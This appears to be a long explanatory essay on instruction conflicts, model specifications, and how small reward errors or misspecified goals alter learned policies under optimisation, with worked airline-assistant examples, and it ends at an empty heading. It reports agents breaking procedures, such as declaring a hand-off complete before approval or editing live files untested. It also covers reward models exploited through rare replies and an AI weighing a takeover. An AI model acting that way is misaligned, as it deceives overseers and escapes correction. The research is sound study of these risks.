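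Clearer wording doesn't always help. *SLBench* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, on written procedures known as skills. In five cases, the agent still broke the procedure after the researchers clarified it. One agent declared a hand-off complete before the reviewer approved it. Another edited files for the live system before testing the change on a trial copy. The paper suggests building such conditions into the sequence of actions instead of adding a clarification at the end.

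### Repairing what the author meant

A model can repair a developer's mistake by satisfying a requirement the developer forgot to put in the prompt. The models in Ismailov and Asanova's study did the same when they solved programming problems with most of the description missing. Such repairs are a large part of why sloppy prompts work as well as they do.

Correcting an oddity in an instruction is a mistake when the oddity is deliberate. For example, the airline might want misspelt complaint letters to train new staff, and the assistant might correct the spelling. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested models on 1,012 questions in English and Chinese with instructions that go against the habits they learn in training, such as writing flawed text or giving wrong answers on purpose. On the English requests for flawed text, GPT-5 scored 83.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 45.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero when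 asked for deliberately wrong answers. Step-by-step reasoning seems to help, as the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 54.2% across all the English questions, compared with 40.3% for the version that doesn't.

A model can also be good at following odd instructions but bad at spotting mistaken ones. Claude 4 Opus scored 83.7% on the requests for flawed text, but 29.6% on questions that needed correcting.

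A model that cannot tell a slip from a deliberate choice could ask which it is. *When and What to Ask* (2026) tests this by deleting details the answer depends on, such as a dosage range, or by inserting confident false claims, and uses a checklist of every point the model should raise before it answers. In medicine and mathematics, one missing detail can change the correct answer, so even a short omission may justify a question. Earlier studies reviewed in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found that models are moderately good at noticing incomplete requests, but often settle on one interpretation without mentioning doubt. Models can also ask too many clarifying questions. They generally ask more than people do, and ask more as a conversation goes on.

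### Two instructions that cannot both hold

Guessing the author's intention is harder when the prompt contains two incompatible requests. An engineer might write "answer in exactly five sentences" and, months later, add "use at least ten sentences". *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) created such conflicts by adding a contradictory demand to each of 100 detailed writing requests. When asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms.

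The models mentioned conflicts much less often when they were only asked to do the task. With one or two conflicts in the prompt, GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the conflict in 45% of cases: in 36% it asked for clarification, and in 9% it chose a resolution and told the user. The Claude models and GPT-4o became more likely to mention conflicts as the number of conflicts grew, so they were least likely to warn the user about a prompt with a single mistake, which is presumably the most common kind.

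In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in five small and mid-sized models. They gave each model two opposing roles of equal authority, such as buyer and seller, and tested eight such pairs with 20 tasks each. When asked directly, the models recognised that the roles were incompatible 72% of the time, but they said so in only 22% of their replies to the tasks. The 72% is based on only one question per pair. Some pairs, such as "helpful" and "cautious", can also both be satisfied in one reply, so not mentioning a conflict is not always a failure.

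The replies still tended to favour one role. One role dominated in 45% of them, and 35% of the apparent compromises leaned towards one role. When the roles were buyer and seller, 48% of replies clearly favoured the buyer and 14% the seller. An airline that tells its assistant to represent the passenger and the company equally might find that it favours the passenger.

The way the prompt presented the two roles also affected the replies. Lee and colleagues sorted replies by how they handled the conflict, then compared the proportions under different prompts. Paraphrasing the line that joined the roles shifted about 3% of replies from one category to another. Changing the structure, for example by blending the two sets of traits without naming the roles, shifted about 28%. Blending made one role dominate more often, while listing the roles separately produced more replies that answered for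 each in turn. These tendencies are consistent, but a developer could not predict them from reading the prompt.

### Contradictions in the developers' own rules

AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale in documents such as Claude's Constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which also guide training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts between the principles. They took random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had models write requests where the two values conflict. In one request, a manager asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The final collection held over 410,000 scenarios.

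Twelve models answered the scenarios, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios, as measured by the standard deviation of these scores.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five broke its rules in 0.7% of the scenarios where they largely agreed, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Some failures came from direct contradictions. One principle required the model to assume the user's best intentions, while safety rules restricted information that could cause harm. When a request had both a research use and a dangerous one, the model broke a rule however it answered. Anthropic's constitution gives reasons for many of its rules,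 which may help a model choose in such cases.

The same figures show that contradictions explain only part of the disagreement. Even where the models differed most, at least one answer passed in about 90% of scenarios. Sometimes the rules allowed very different answers. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused and only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, but all the replies complied with the specification. Models can also agree when the rules are flawed. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification also instructed them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

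Three language models judged compliance, and any two of them agreed on only 68–77% of replies. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. OpenAI's o3 passed the reply because it contained nothing false, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed it because leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. When a language model supplies the training reward, an ambiguous sentence in a specification can make that reward inconsistent too.

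## Why a tiny reward error can flip the best policy

Suppose a language model scores the airline assistant's replies during training, and an ambiguous sentence in the scoring model's instructions leads it to score one kind of reply 0.02 too high. Training then searches for the best policy under this slightly wrong reward, and that policy may behave very differently from the one the airline wanted. Whether it is also much worse depends on whether the error is small for every possible reply or only on average.

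### How an error adds up over several steps

An action often affects later rewards as well as the immediate one. Asking a passenger for a booking number achieves nothing by itself, but it lets the assistant solve the problem two messages later. Reinforcement learning therefore ranks actions by their value, which is the immediate reward plus the rewards that follow if every later action is the best available. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its full amount, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The optimal value of action *a* in state *s* satisfies the Bellman equation:

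Q\*(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ × E[max Q\*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s*′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and E is the average over possible next states.

If the reward is wrong by at most *c* at every step, the value can be wrong by *c* from the current step, γ*c* from the next, γ²*c* from the one after, and so on. The series adds up to *c*/(1 − γ). Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, a mostly theoretical paper on how language models respond to changes in reward, starts from this standard result:

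max |Q\*(proxy) − Q\*(true)| ≤ max |R̃ − R| / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.02 per step can change a value by 2, but the total reward grows by the same factor. If each step earns between 0 and 1, a policy can collect up to 100, so an error of 2 is 2% of that maximum. When the assistant gets a single score for a whole reply, there is only one step, so no value changes by more than 0.02.

An error that is the same for every action, such as the scoring program adding five points to every reply, shifts all the values equally, so the best action stays the same.

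### A complete change of behaviour that costs 0.01

A small reward error changes an action's measured value by a proportionate amount, but it can also change which action ranks highest. Suppose an airline has cancelled a passenger's flight. Offering a seat on the next one has a true value of 1.00, and offering a refund has a true value of 0.99. A policy that always takes the highest-valued action offers the seat. If the reward scores refunds 0.02 too high, the refund's measured value is 1.01, and the best policy now offers every passenger in that situation a refund. The behaviour has changed completely, while the true value of each conversation has fallen by 0.01.

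This is a threshold effect. The best policy changes only when the error exceeds 0.01, so an error of 0.009 would have changed no replies and an error of 0.011 would have changed all of them. Making the error larger than that has no further effect. Scoring refunds 0.5 too high leads to the same refunds, and the same 0.01 loss in true reward, as scoring them 0.011 too high.

The loss of true reward stays small because the error can change which action looks best only when the actions are nearly tied. If each action's estimated value is wrong by at most *d*, the gap between two actions can shrink by at most 2*d*, so a worse action can look best only if its true value is within 2*d* of the best one's. Over many steps, if the reward is wrong by at most *c* per step, the regret (the true reward lost compared with the best policy) is at most 2*c*/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is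 because the error can raise the wrong policy's reward by up to *c* per step and lower the best policy's by the same amount. For an assistant that gets one score per reply, an error of at most 0.02 therefore loses at most 0.04 of true reward per reply, however much the behaviour changes.

That limit applies only to what the true reward measures. An airline that scores each conversation separately may rate a refund almost as highly as a new seat, but it could run short of cash if ten thousand passengers get refunds on the same day.

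*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) calls the difference in value between two actions the action gap. The smaller the gap, the more likely an error is to cause the wrong choice, but the less value that choice loses.

The overall loss also depends on how common near ties are. Suppose the share of situations with a gap below some small size is proportional to that size. Halving the error then halves both the share of situations where the choice can flip and the largest possible loss from each flip, so the maximum overall loss falls to a quarter. Kolomeytsev (2026) proves a more general version of this relationship in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*. When near ties are rare, the harm from an error that is small everywhere shrinks faster than the error.

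Errors cause the greatest average loss when the gap between two options' values is about as large as the error, according to the 2016 thesis *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose random errors change this gap by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the gap is 0.002, the choice is nearly a coin toss, but the average loss is only about 0.001. If the gap is 0.06, errors so rarely change the choice that the average loss is below 0.0001. The average loss is greatest, at about 0.003, when the gap is around 0.015.

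Combining several rewards can reduce the effect of an error in one of them. At the airline's intended weight of 0.3, a customer rating that is 0.02 too high for refunds raises their total score by only 0.006. That is less than the seat's lead of 0.01, so the assistant still offers the seat. Xu shows that when fixed weights add up to 1, the error in the combined reward is never larger than the largest error in any component.

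### Exact ties and incomplete rewards

Xu focuses mainly on actions that have exactly the same value. If each state has a single best action, and still does under all slightly different rewards, the best policy changes continuously with the reward. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so under these conditions a small enough error doesn't change the best choice in a given state.

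When two actions tie for best, a tiny change in the reward can switch which one is chosen, whatever rule breaks the tie. Xu proves this by raising the value of the action that wasn't chosen by a tiny amount ε, then working backwards through the Bellman equation to find a reward that produces the new values. This reward differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), yet the choice switches however small ε is. Dividing the probability equally among the tied actions doesn't prevent abrupt changes in the policy. With ten tied actions, the slightest bonus for one raises its probability from 10% to 100%.

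Xu argues that ties are common in language because many wordings are equally good. Graders that award only 1 or 0 create more ties, since every route to a correct answer gets the same score. If the true reward is tied as well, switching between tied policies does no harm. It can do harm when the tie exists only because the proxy leaves something out. Suppose the airline's grader only checks whether the assistant states the correct refund amount. A reply scores 1 whether or not it also explains how to claim the refund, so the best policy under that reward may omit the explanation. The reward error in this example is not tiny, though, because the proxy leaves out the full value of the explanation.

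Xu cites experiments by Fu and colleagues as evidence that incomplete rewards matter. They trained models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of prompts on which it obeyed every constraint, such as a required format or length, fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. This fits the theory that training can erode behaviour the reward ignores, though a drop of 5.5 percentage points is not a large, abrupt change.

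Developers can also break ties on purpose. Xu describes a reward by Aggarwal and Welleck that gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for every token by which the model's reasoning missed a requested length. Models trained with it learned to control their length without losing accuracy. This is weak evidence that a tiny reward change can have a large effect, because the penalty adds up to 0.3 when the model misses the target by 1,000 tokens.

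Much larger changes can have little effect when the best action scores far more than the alternatives. *MiniOpt* (2026) trained a model to solve optimisation problems, with a reward of 2 for a correct solution and penalties of 1.5 and 2 for two grades of failure. Reducing the penalties to 0 and 1 left accuracy almost the same, as expected, because a correct solution still scored at least 2 points more than any failure. The change did make the model's behaviour less varied during training, which measuring accuracy alone would not have shown.

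### How randomness smooths the jump

Training can also reward the policy for keeping some randomness. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, and entropy regularisation adds α times the entropy to the reward. The best policy is then a softmax of the action values, with α as its temperature:

π(*a* | *s*) = exp(Q(*s*, *a*)/α) / Σ exp(Q(*s*, *b*)/α)

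The sum is over all available actions *b*, and Q now includes the entropy bonuses from later steps. With two actions and a single step, the probability of choosing the first action is 1/(1 + exp(−gap/α)), where the gap is the first action's value minus the second's. In the cancelled-flight example, the gap changes from +0.01 to −0.01.

| Temperature α | Probability of offering the seat, correct reward | Probability with the error | True reward lost through the error |
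|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the error only nudges the policy. At 0.001, the policy flips almost as completely as one with no randomness.

Xu proves that the probability of any action changes by no more than the largest reward error divided by 2α(1 − γ), where α is the temperature and γ is the discount factor. For a single scored reply and an error of 0.02, the limit is 0.1 at a temperature of 0.1, twice the actual change. At a temperature of 0.001 the limit is 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. At any temperature above zero, the probabilities change continuously with the reward, but at low temperatures they can change so quickly that a developer would see a sudden jump.

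High temperatures lead to more bad replies even when the reward is perfect. Suppose the assistant could also write a bad reply with a reward of 0.50. At a temperature of 0.1, it would write that reply in about one in 280 conversations. If there were a thousand such replies, the policy would choose one of them 78% of the time.

Language-model developers more often penalise distance from the starting model, which gives most bad replies a very low probability. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move further apart. When replies earn equal reward, the penalty favours those the starting model was more likely to write.

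### An error that is small only on average

So far, the error has been at most 0.02 for every reply. Developers can rarely establish such a limit for a reward model, which learns from examples to predict people's ratings. They can measure its average error on a sample of replies, but this is a much weaker assurance.

Suppose one reply in 10,000 in the airline's data promises a refund that the airline doesn't owe. The true reward is 0 for that reply and 1 for an ordinary good one. The reward model scores every reply correctly except the false promise, which it scores 2. Its average error is only 2/10,000 = 0.0002, but the best policy under its scores makes the false promise every time and earns no true reward. An error of 0.02 on every reply is a hundred times larger on average, but it can lower the true reward by at most 0.04.

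Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. It happens because optimisation can move the policy to replies that hardly appear in the reward model's training data. Fluri's summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The data may contain many ordinary harmful answers, all correctly scored, but almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could score such answers highly with almost no increase in its average error, and the policy could learn to give them.

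Fluri and colleagues ask when a reward model's low average error guarantees a good policy. They express the error as a fraction of the true reward's range and scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution *D* gives the probability of each state-action pair in the reward model's training data. They call *D* safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a regret below some limit *L*.

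Their positive result is that if *D* gives every combination some probability, a low enough average error always keeps regret below the limit. An average error of ε leaves room for an error of at most ε/*p* on a case with probability *p*. Making ε much smaller than the lowest *p* therefore makes the error small everywhere, which brings back the reassuring worst-case argument. The following condition is sufficient:

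ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of *J* / range of *R*) × min *D* × *L*

*J* is a policy's total discounted reward, and its range is the difference in *J* between the best and worst policies. Min *D* is the probability of the rarest case. The condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

The last two factors make the condition demanding. For a single scored reply, the factors before them come to at most about 0.7. If the rarest reply has a probability of one in a million and the airline accepts a regret of 0.1, the average error must be below 0.00000007. The rarest reply in a real language model is far less likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token replies, so at least one has a probability of 10^−94 or less. No test could confirm that the average error is small enough to satisfy the condition.

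The negative result applies to any fixed limit on the average error, ε, above zero. A data distribution is unsafe if a bad policy's cases together make up less than ε of the data, because a reward model can be very wrong on those cases and accurate everywhere else. Sometimes no data distribution is safe. For example, if ε is 1% and more than 100 bad policies have no cases in common, at least one policy's cases must make up less than 1% of the data. Fluri suggests that harmful answers in different styles or languages could create this situation.

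These are worst-case results, in which a single bad reward model is enough for a data distribution to count as unsafe, even if training would be very unlikely to produce that model. Fluri notes that neural networks often do better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real failures the mismatch explains. The results also concern policies that fully optimise the learned reward. A weaker training run may never find the rare reply, which is one reason the harm can grow with a model's capability.

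A reward model's average accuracy is also a poor predictor of how well ordinary training works. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy within the same training budget, because the policy improves slowly if the reward model's scores vary too little between the replies the policy currently writes. In some cases, a proxy even worked better than the true reward because its scores varied more.

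### What a penalty for moving away changes

The KL penalty makes rare replies harder to exploit. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(R̃/λ), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model makes a false refund promise once in a million replies, λ is 0.1, and the reward model gives every other reply a score of 1. A score of 2 for the false promise would raise its probability to only about 2%, but a score of 3 would raise it to 99.8%.

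The average error would still be only three in a million. As a reply gets rarer, the penalty grows much more slowly than the average error shrinks. To reach even odds, a reply needs a score advantage of λ times the logarithm of its rarity, or about 1.4 here. If the reply were a thousand times rarer, it would need only 0.7 more, while the same scoring error would add a thousandth as much to the average.

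Fluri and colleagues prove that error-regret mismatch can persist under a KL penalty of any strength. This can happen whenever the starting model gives some bad reply to each prompt a low enough probability. They expect this condition to hold for real language models, which give most possible replies almost no probability.

The penalty also weakens the positive result. With full coverage and a low enough average error, the result guarantees only that the new policy has less regret than the starting model, as long as the starting model isn't already the best policy under the true reward and the penalty. The new policy may still be poor, because the penalty keeps it close to the starting model even when the reward is accurate.

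In the refund example, a cap on scores would help more. If scores could not exceed 1, the false promise would have no advantage over the other replies, and its probability would stay at one in a million or less. The cap works only if good replies already score near it and the penalty is reasonably strong. With λ at 0.001, for example, a score advantage of 0.02 would raise the probability of the false promise to 99.8%.

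### One altered reward model

Xu also tested directly whether a small reward change has a large effect. Xu trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each type of prompt. Model-1 and Model-2 had the same training data in the same proportions, and the only planned difference was a slight change to the safety reward model. Their results differed substantially across a range of safety and human-values benchmarks unlike the training data.

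For Model-3, Xu kept Model-1's reward models but removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had struggled to classify as unsafe or normal. The results again changed considerably. Xu concludes that the final policy is extremely sensitive to both the rewards and the data.

The experiment doesn't establish this, partly because the paper calls the reward change slight without reporting how much any scores changed. A minor edit to a reward model's training could change its scores on certain prompts by a large amount, and a large change in behaviour would then be proportionate. The 200 prompts were also not a random sample. They lay on the boundary between requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse, where the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so they may have had far more influence than 200 ordinary prompts.

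It is also unclear how much the results would have differed without any change. Two training runs with identical rewards and data can produce different models because of the random seed, a number that determines chance events such as the order of the examples. Xu reports no repeated runs or error bars. The closest evidence is a remark, without figures, that two training frameworks gave comparable results. Xu acknowledges that run-to-run variation is common and that the paper's theory lacks systematic experimental validation.

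Estimates of this variation differ widely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about reinforcement learning on one or a few graphics processors, puts the standard deviation between seeds at about 5 percentage points. At that level, a developer would need about 16 runs with each reward to reliably detect a 5-point difference, and about 99 to detect a 2-point difference. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when one fine-tuning recipe was repeated with new seeds, the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bars suggest, because those bars reflect only the limited number of test questions.

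Larger models' results may vary less between training runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, using three seeds per setting. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 for those with 32 billion. If Xu's 72-billion-parameter model were equally consistent, chance would be unlikely to explain large differences in its results. But that training rewarded accuracy. The share of the 32-billion-parameter models' programs that failed by exceeding time or memory limits varied more, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points in two settings.

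Xu's benchmarks measured safety on unfamiliar prompts, which may also vary more than accuracy on the trained task. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, with the same data and settings. That model had only a billion parameters and was trained with supervised fine-tuning, so the range may not hold for larger models or other training methods. The tests also add noise when models sample their replies. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that verdicts on whether a model had refused a harmful request flipped between repeated samples 19.4% of the time at a typical level of randomness, although averaging partly cancels out these flips.

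Training several copies with each of Xu's reward models, using different random seeds, would show whether changing the reward model makes more difference than changing the seed. Comparing the two safety reward models' scores on the same replies, including replies from the trained models, would show whether the difference between the reward models is small.

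## What stronger optimisation does to a slightly wrong goal

A reward model that overrates false refund promises does little harm while the airline's assistant almost never writes one. It does more harm when training pushes harder towards high scores, by running for longer, using a larger model or relaxing the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward model's error stays the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the stronger optimisation.

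### A future without boredom

Some writers on AI risk expect strong optimisation of a slightly wrong goal to destroy nearly everything people care about. The classic statement is *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009), which argues that the long-term future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. One example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another is a mind that wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether the discovery or the friend exists.

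Yudkowsky says in the essay that losing any one of several values would be enough to ruin the future, but also that "Not every single blow will shatter all value". Each error in his examples removes a whole value, which is a larger error than a reward weight that is off by 0.1. He mostly states his conclusion and relies on his earlier posts for the argument.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically how leaving something out of a goal can do a lot of damage. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and a robot optimises a proxy that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Under some further conditions, people end up worse off than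 when the robot started, with no limit on how much worse. The main conditions are that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy measures only the first two. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with a score of 3 on each measured attribute and 6 on each unmeasured one, a total of 18. Moving resources to the measured attributes could first raise the total to 20, with all four scores at 5. Continuing until the unmeasured scores reach zero would lower it to about 14.

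### Milder errors and weaker optimisers

A model that learns human values from many examples may make milder mistakes than someone who lists them by hand, who could easily forget one. A written description of a face might leave out the nostrils, but an image generator trained on photographs nearly always includes them, even if the face looks slightly off. A learned version of human values might give variety and friendship roughly the right weight, and a future based on it could still be very good.

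The comparison with faces is a little too favourable. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas a strong optimiser would be more like a search for the image that scores highest on a face detector. Such a search can find an image that scores highly because of the detector's mistakes and looks nothing like a face.

The fragility argument also relies on nobody being able to correct the goal later. If an AI system gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people correct its errors faster than its influence grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes to the proxy can, in theory, make optimisation beneficial again.

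Fragility therefore measures how sensitive the outcome is to errors in the goal. It depends on which errors occur and on the process that turns the goal into an outcome. Two people who agree about the error may still disagree about fragility because one imagines a single unstoppable maximiser and the other imagines many limited systems under human supervision.

How much a small difference matters also depends on the values. Optimising a future intensely for one set of values doesn't always make it nearly worthless by a slightly different set. A world with as many paperclips as possible also satisfies someone who wants at least one. An agent that gives some weight to what others want may leave them well off too, if there are plenty of resources. An assistant with a slightly wrong idea of honesty will behave much like an honest one in ordinary conversations, and may behave differently only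 when it searches for extreme ways to satisfy its idea.

Two other questions are easy to confuse with this one. The first is whether people who disagree slightly today would come to share the same values after enough reflection, which would make their present differences matter less. The second is whether an AI system would try to take control, which is separate from how good the future would be if it did. A system that could take over easily might do so even if it considered a human-run future 99% as good as its own. The fragility of value affects this decision more when a takeover would be risky, because a system that expects almost nothing of value from a human-run future has more reason to take the risk.

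### One misvalued state in four

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about part of this debate. In its model, researchers first check whether an agent's goal *g* is similar to human values *f*. If it is, they let the agent optimise the world and never correct it.

An optimiser, in their definition, starts with a probability for each possible state of the world and changes those probabilities according to the goal and a strength *k*. At *k* = 0 it changes nothing. As *k* rises, the average value of *g* never falls, and as *k* grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where *g* is close to its maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, where *p*(*x*) is the starting probability of state *x*:

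P(*x*) = *p*(*x*) exp(*k* *g*(*x*)) / Σ *p*(*y*) exp(*k* *g*(*y*))

The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with *k* equal to 1 divided by the strength of the penalty. Weakening the penalty therefore makes the optimiser stronger.

Cross and colleagues call a goal catastrophic if unlimited optimisation drives average human value to its lowest possible level for every starting distribution and every optimiser that fits their definition of an optimiser.

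Their simplest example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. Humans give a value of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to diverting one or the other, and 0 to diverting both, which makes them crash. The agent agrees about the first three states but gives the crash a value of 1. To see what happens at different strengths, suppose the crash starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and the other three states are equally likely. The Boltzmann formula then gives these results:

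| Strength *k* | Probability of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 0.01 |

Up to a strength of 20, the average improves because the optimiser mostly replaces diversions with the best route. A developer who watched only the average would see steady progress while crashes became about 20 times as likely.

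A quantiliser, which picks at random from the top share of options instead of always taking the best, would do much less damage with the same wrong goal. If it picked from the top 10% here, the probability of a crash would be 1% and the average human value would be 0.89.

The similarity test in this example limits the share of states where the two sets of values disagree. If humans give no state a perfect value of 1, a catastrophic goal can pass whenever the test allows even one wrong state. In the proof, this goal matches the human values everywhere except in the worst state, which it rates 1. With 20 switches there are over a million combinations, so a test that tolerated errors in one combination per million would let a catastrophic goal through.

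The test can allow more errors when humans rate some states as perfect. If the agent also gave one of those states a value of 1, an optimiser could choose that state, so a catastrophic goal must undervalue all of them as well as overvalue the worst state. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, a catastrophic goal needs at least 101 errors, as long as humans use at least three different values. Fewer errors can still cause a disaster with some optimisers, but not with all.

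### A spike too thin to find

The second test covers worlds described by several continuous quantities, such as the positions of objects. Human values and the agent's goal both vary smoothly between 0 and 1. The goal passes if it differs from human values by more than a tolerance α in only a small share β of the states the researchers sample. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic goal can pass this test however small α and β are.

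The proof starts with the human values and flattens the extremes slightly, so that no state quite reaches 1. It then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at the state humans consider worst, and a second spike that falls to 0 somewhere else to keep the goal on the required scale. If the spikes are narrow enough, the share of wrong states stays below β, but an unlimited optimiser still ends up in the state humans consider worst.

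Spikes are especially easy to miss when the world has many dimensions. With ten quantities that each run from 0 to 1, a spike with a radius of 0.1 fills about one four-billionth of the space, so a billion random checks would probably miss it.

A limit on the largest error, rather than on the share of states with large errors, does rule this out, for the same reason that it kept the airline's loss to at most twice the reward error. But sampling can't establish such a limit, because there may be a very large error in a state that nobody sampled.

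These theorems prove that harmful goals can pass the tests, but not that training would produce such goals. Cross and colleagues call the goal with the spike unnatural, and expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Training seems more likely to produce simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. Changing the language can make the estimated probability of a given goal as high or as low as you like.

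### The right values in the wrong proportions

In the third test, the agent must care about everything that humans care about, but it may make different trade-offs between those things. The example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. On a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where neither can improve without the other getting worse. Cross and colleagues prove that any point on this frontier is optimal for some goal that passes the test. Under one such goal, the agent gives up customer satisfaction altogether to serve as many meals as possible.

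This is better than what the spike allows, because the agent at least ends up on the frontier. Whether that prevents disaster depends on how bad the frontier's worst point is. But the test allows the proportions to be wrong by any amount, so we can learn little from it about slightly wrong weights.

Slightly wrong weights can do fairly little harm even under perfect optimisation. Suppose the airline's assistant can achieve any combination of correctness and customer rating whose squares add to at most 1. With the intended weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best possible total is 0.762. Perfectly optimising the mistaken weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives a result that totals 0.749 under the intended weights. The total falls by less than 2%, and a stronger optimiser cannot increase the loss because the assistant has already reached the best point for the mistaken weights.

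A reward with a small weight can also have a large effect. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward for reaching its final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy adds a reward one twentieth as large for staying at a stepping stone towards the goal, and the best policy under this proxy is to stay there forever.

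An airline could make the same mistake by giving its assistant 20 points for resolving a case and one point for each clarifying question. If a new case arrives only every 100 messages, resolving cases earns an average of 0.2 points per message, while asking endless questions earns 1. Although a single question earns far less than a resolved case, the assistant can earn five times as many points per message by asking questions as by doing its job.

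### How much a safe goal has to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that a very capable agent tends towards catastrophe unless its goal contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Their argument covers fixed goals that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

The paper compares two agents that know nothing about human values. A robot with random controls falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random score of its camera images is dangerous because it is competent, and it might rearrange the whole world to raise the score. The paper defines catastrophe as performance below a threshold somewhere between these two baselines.

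Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits that the proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/*p*) × D(*v*, *u*)

Here *v* is the safety threshold, and *u* is roughly the true reward from optimising a random goal. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and *u*. Finally, *p* is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most easily attained outcome if it tried. A low *p* raises the requirement because the goal has to identify many safe outcomes in case most of them turn out to be impossible.

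With *v* = 0.5, *u* = 0.001 and *p* at one in a million, the minimum is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not much for a modern AI system. Marklund and colleagues consider the requirement prohibitive because they think specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of them.

The theorem also assumes that an agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Human values are far more structured. For example, someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second theorem lets outcomes in the same group share a value, but it still assumes that an agent can learn nothing about one group's value from another's. A model that generalises well from examples might therefore need much less information than either theorem requires.

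Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However tight the limit on how much information a proxy can contain, some proxy within that limit, optimised to some strength, does better than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they actually turn out. The theorem doesn't give the optimisation strength a developer should use.

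### Why true reward can rise and then fall

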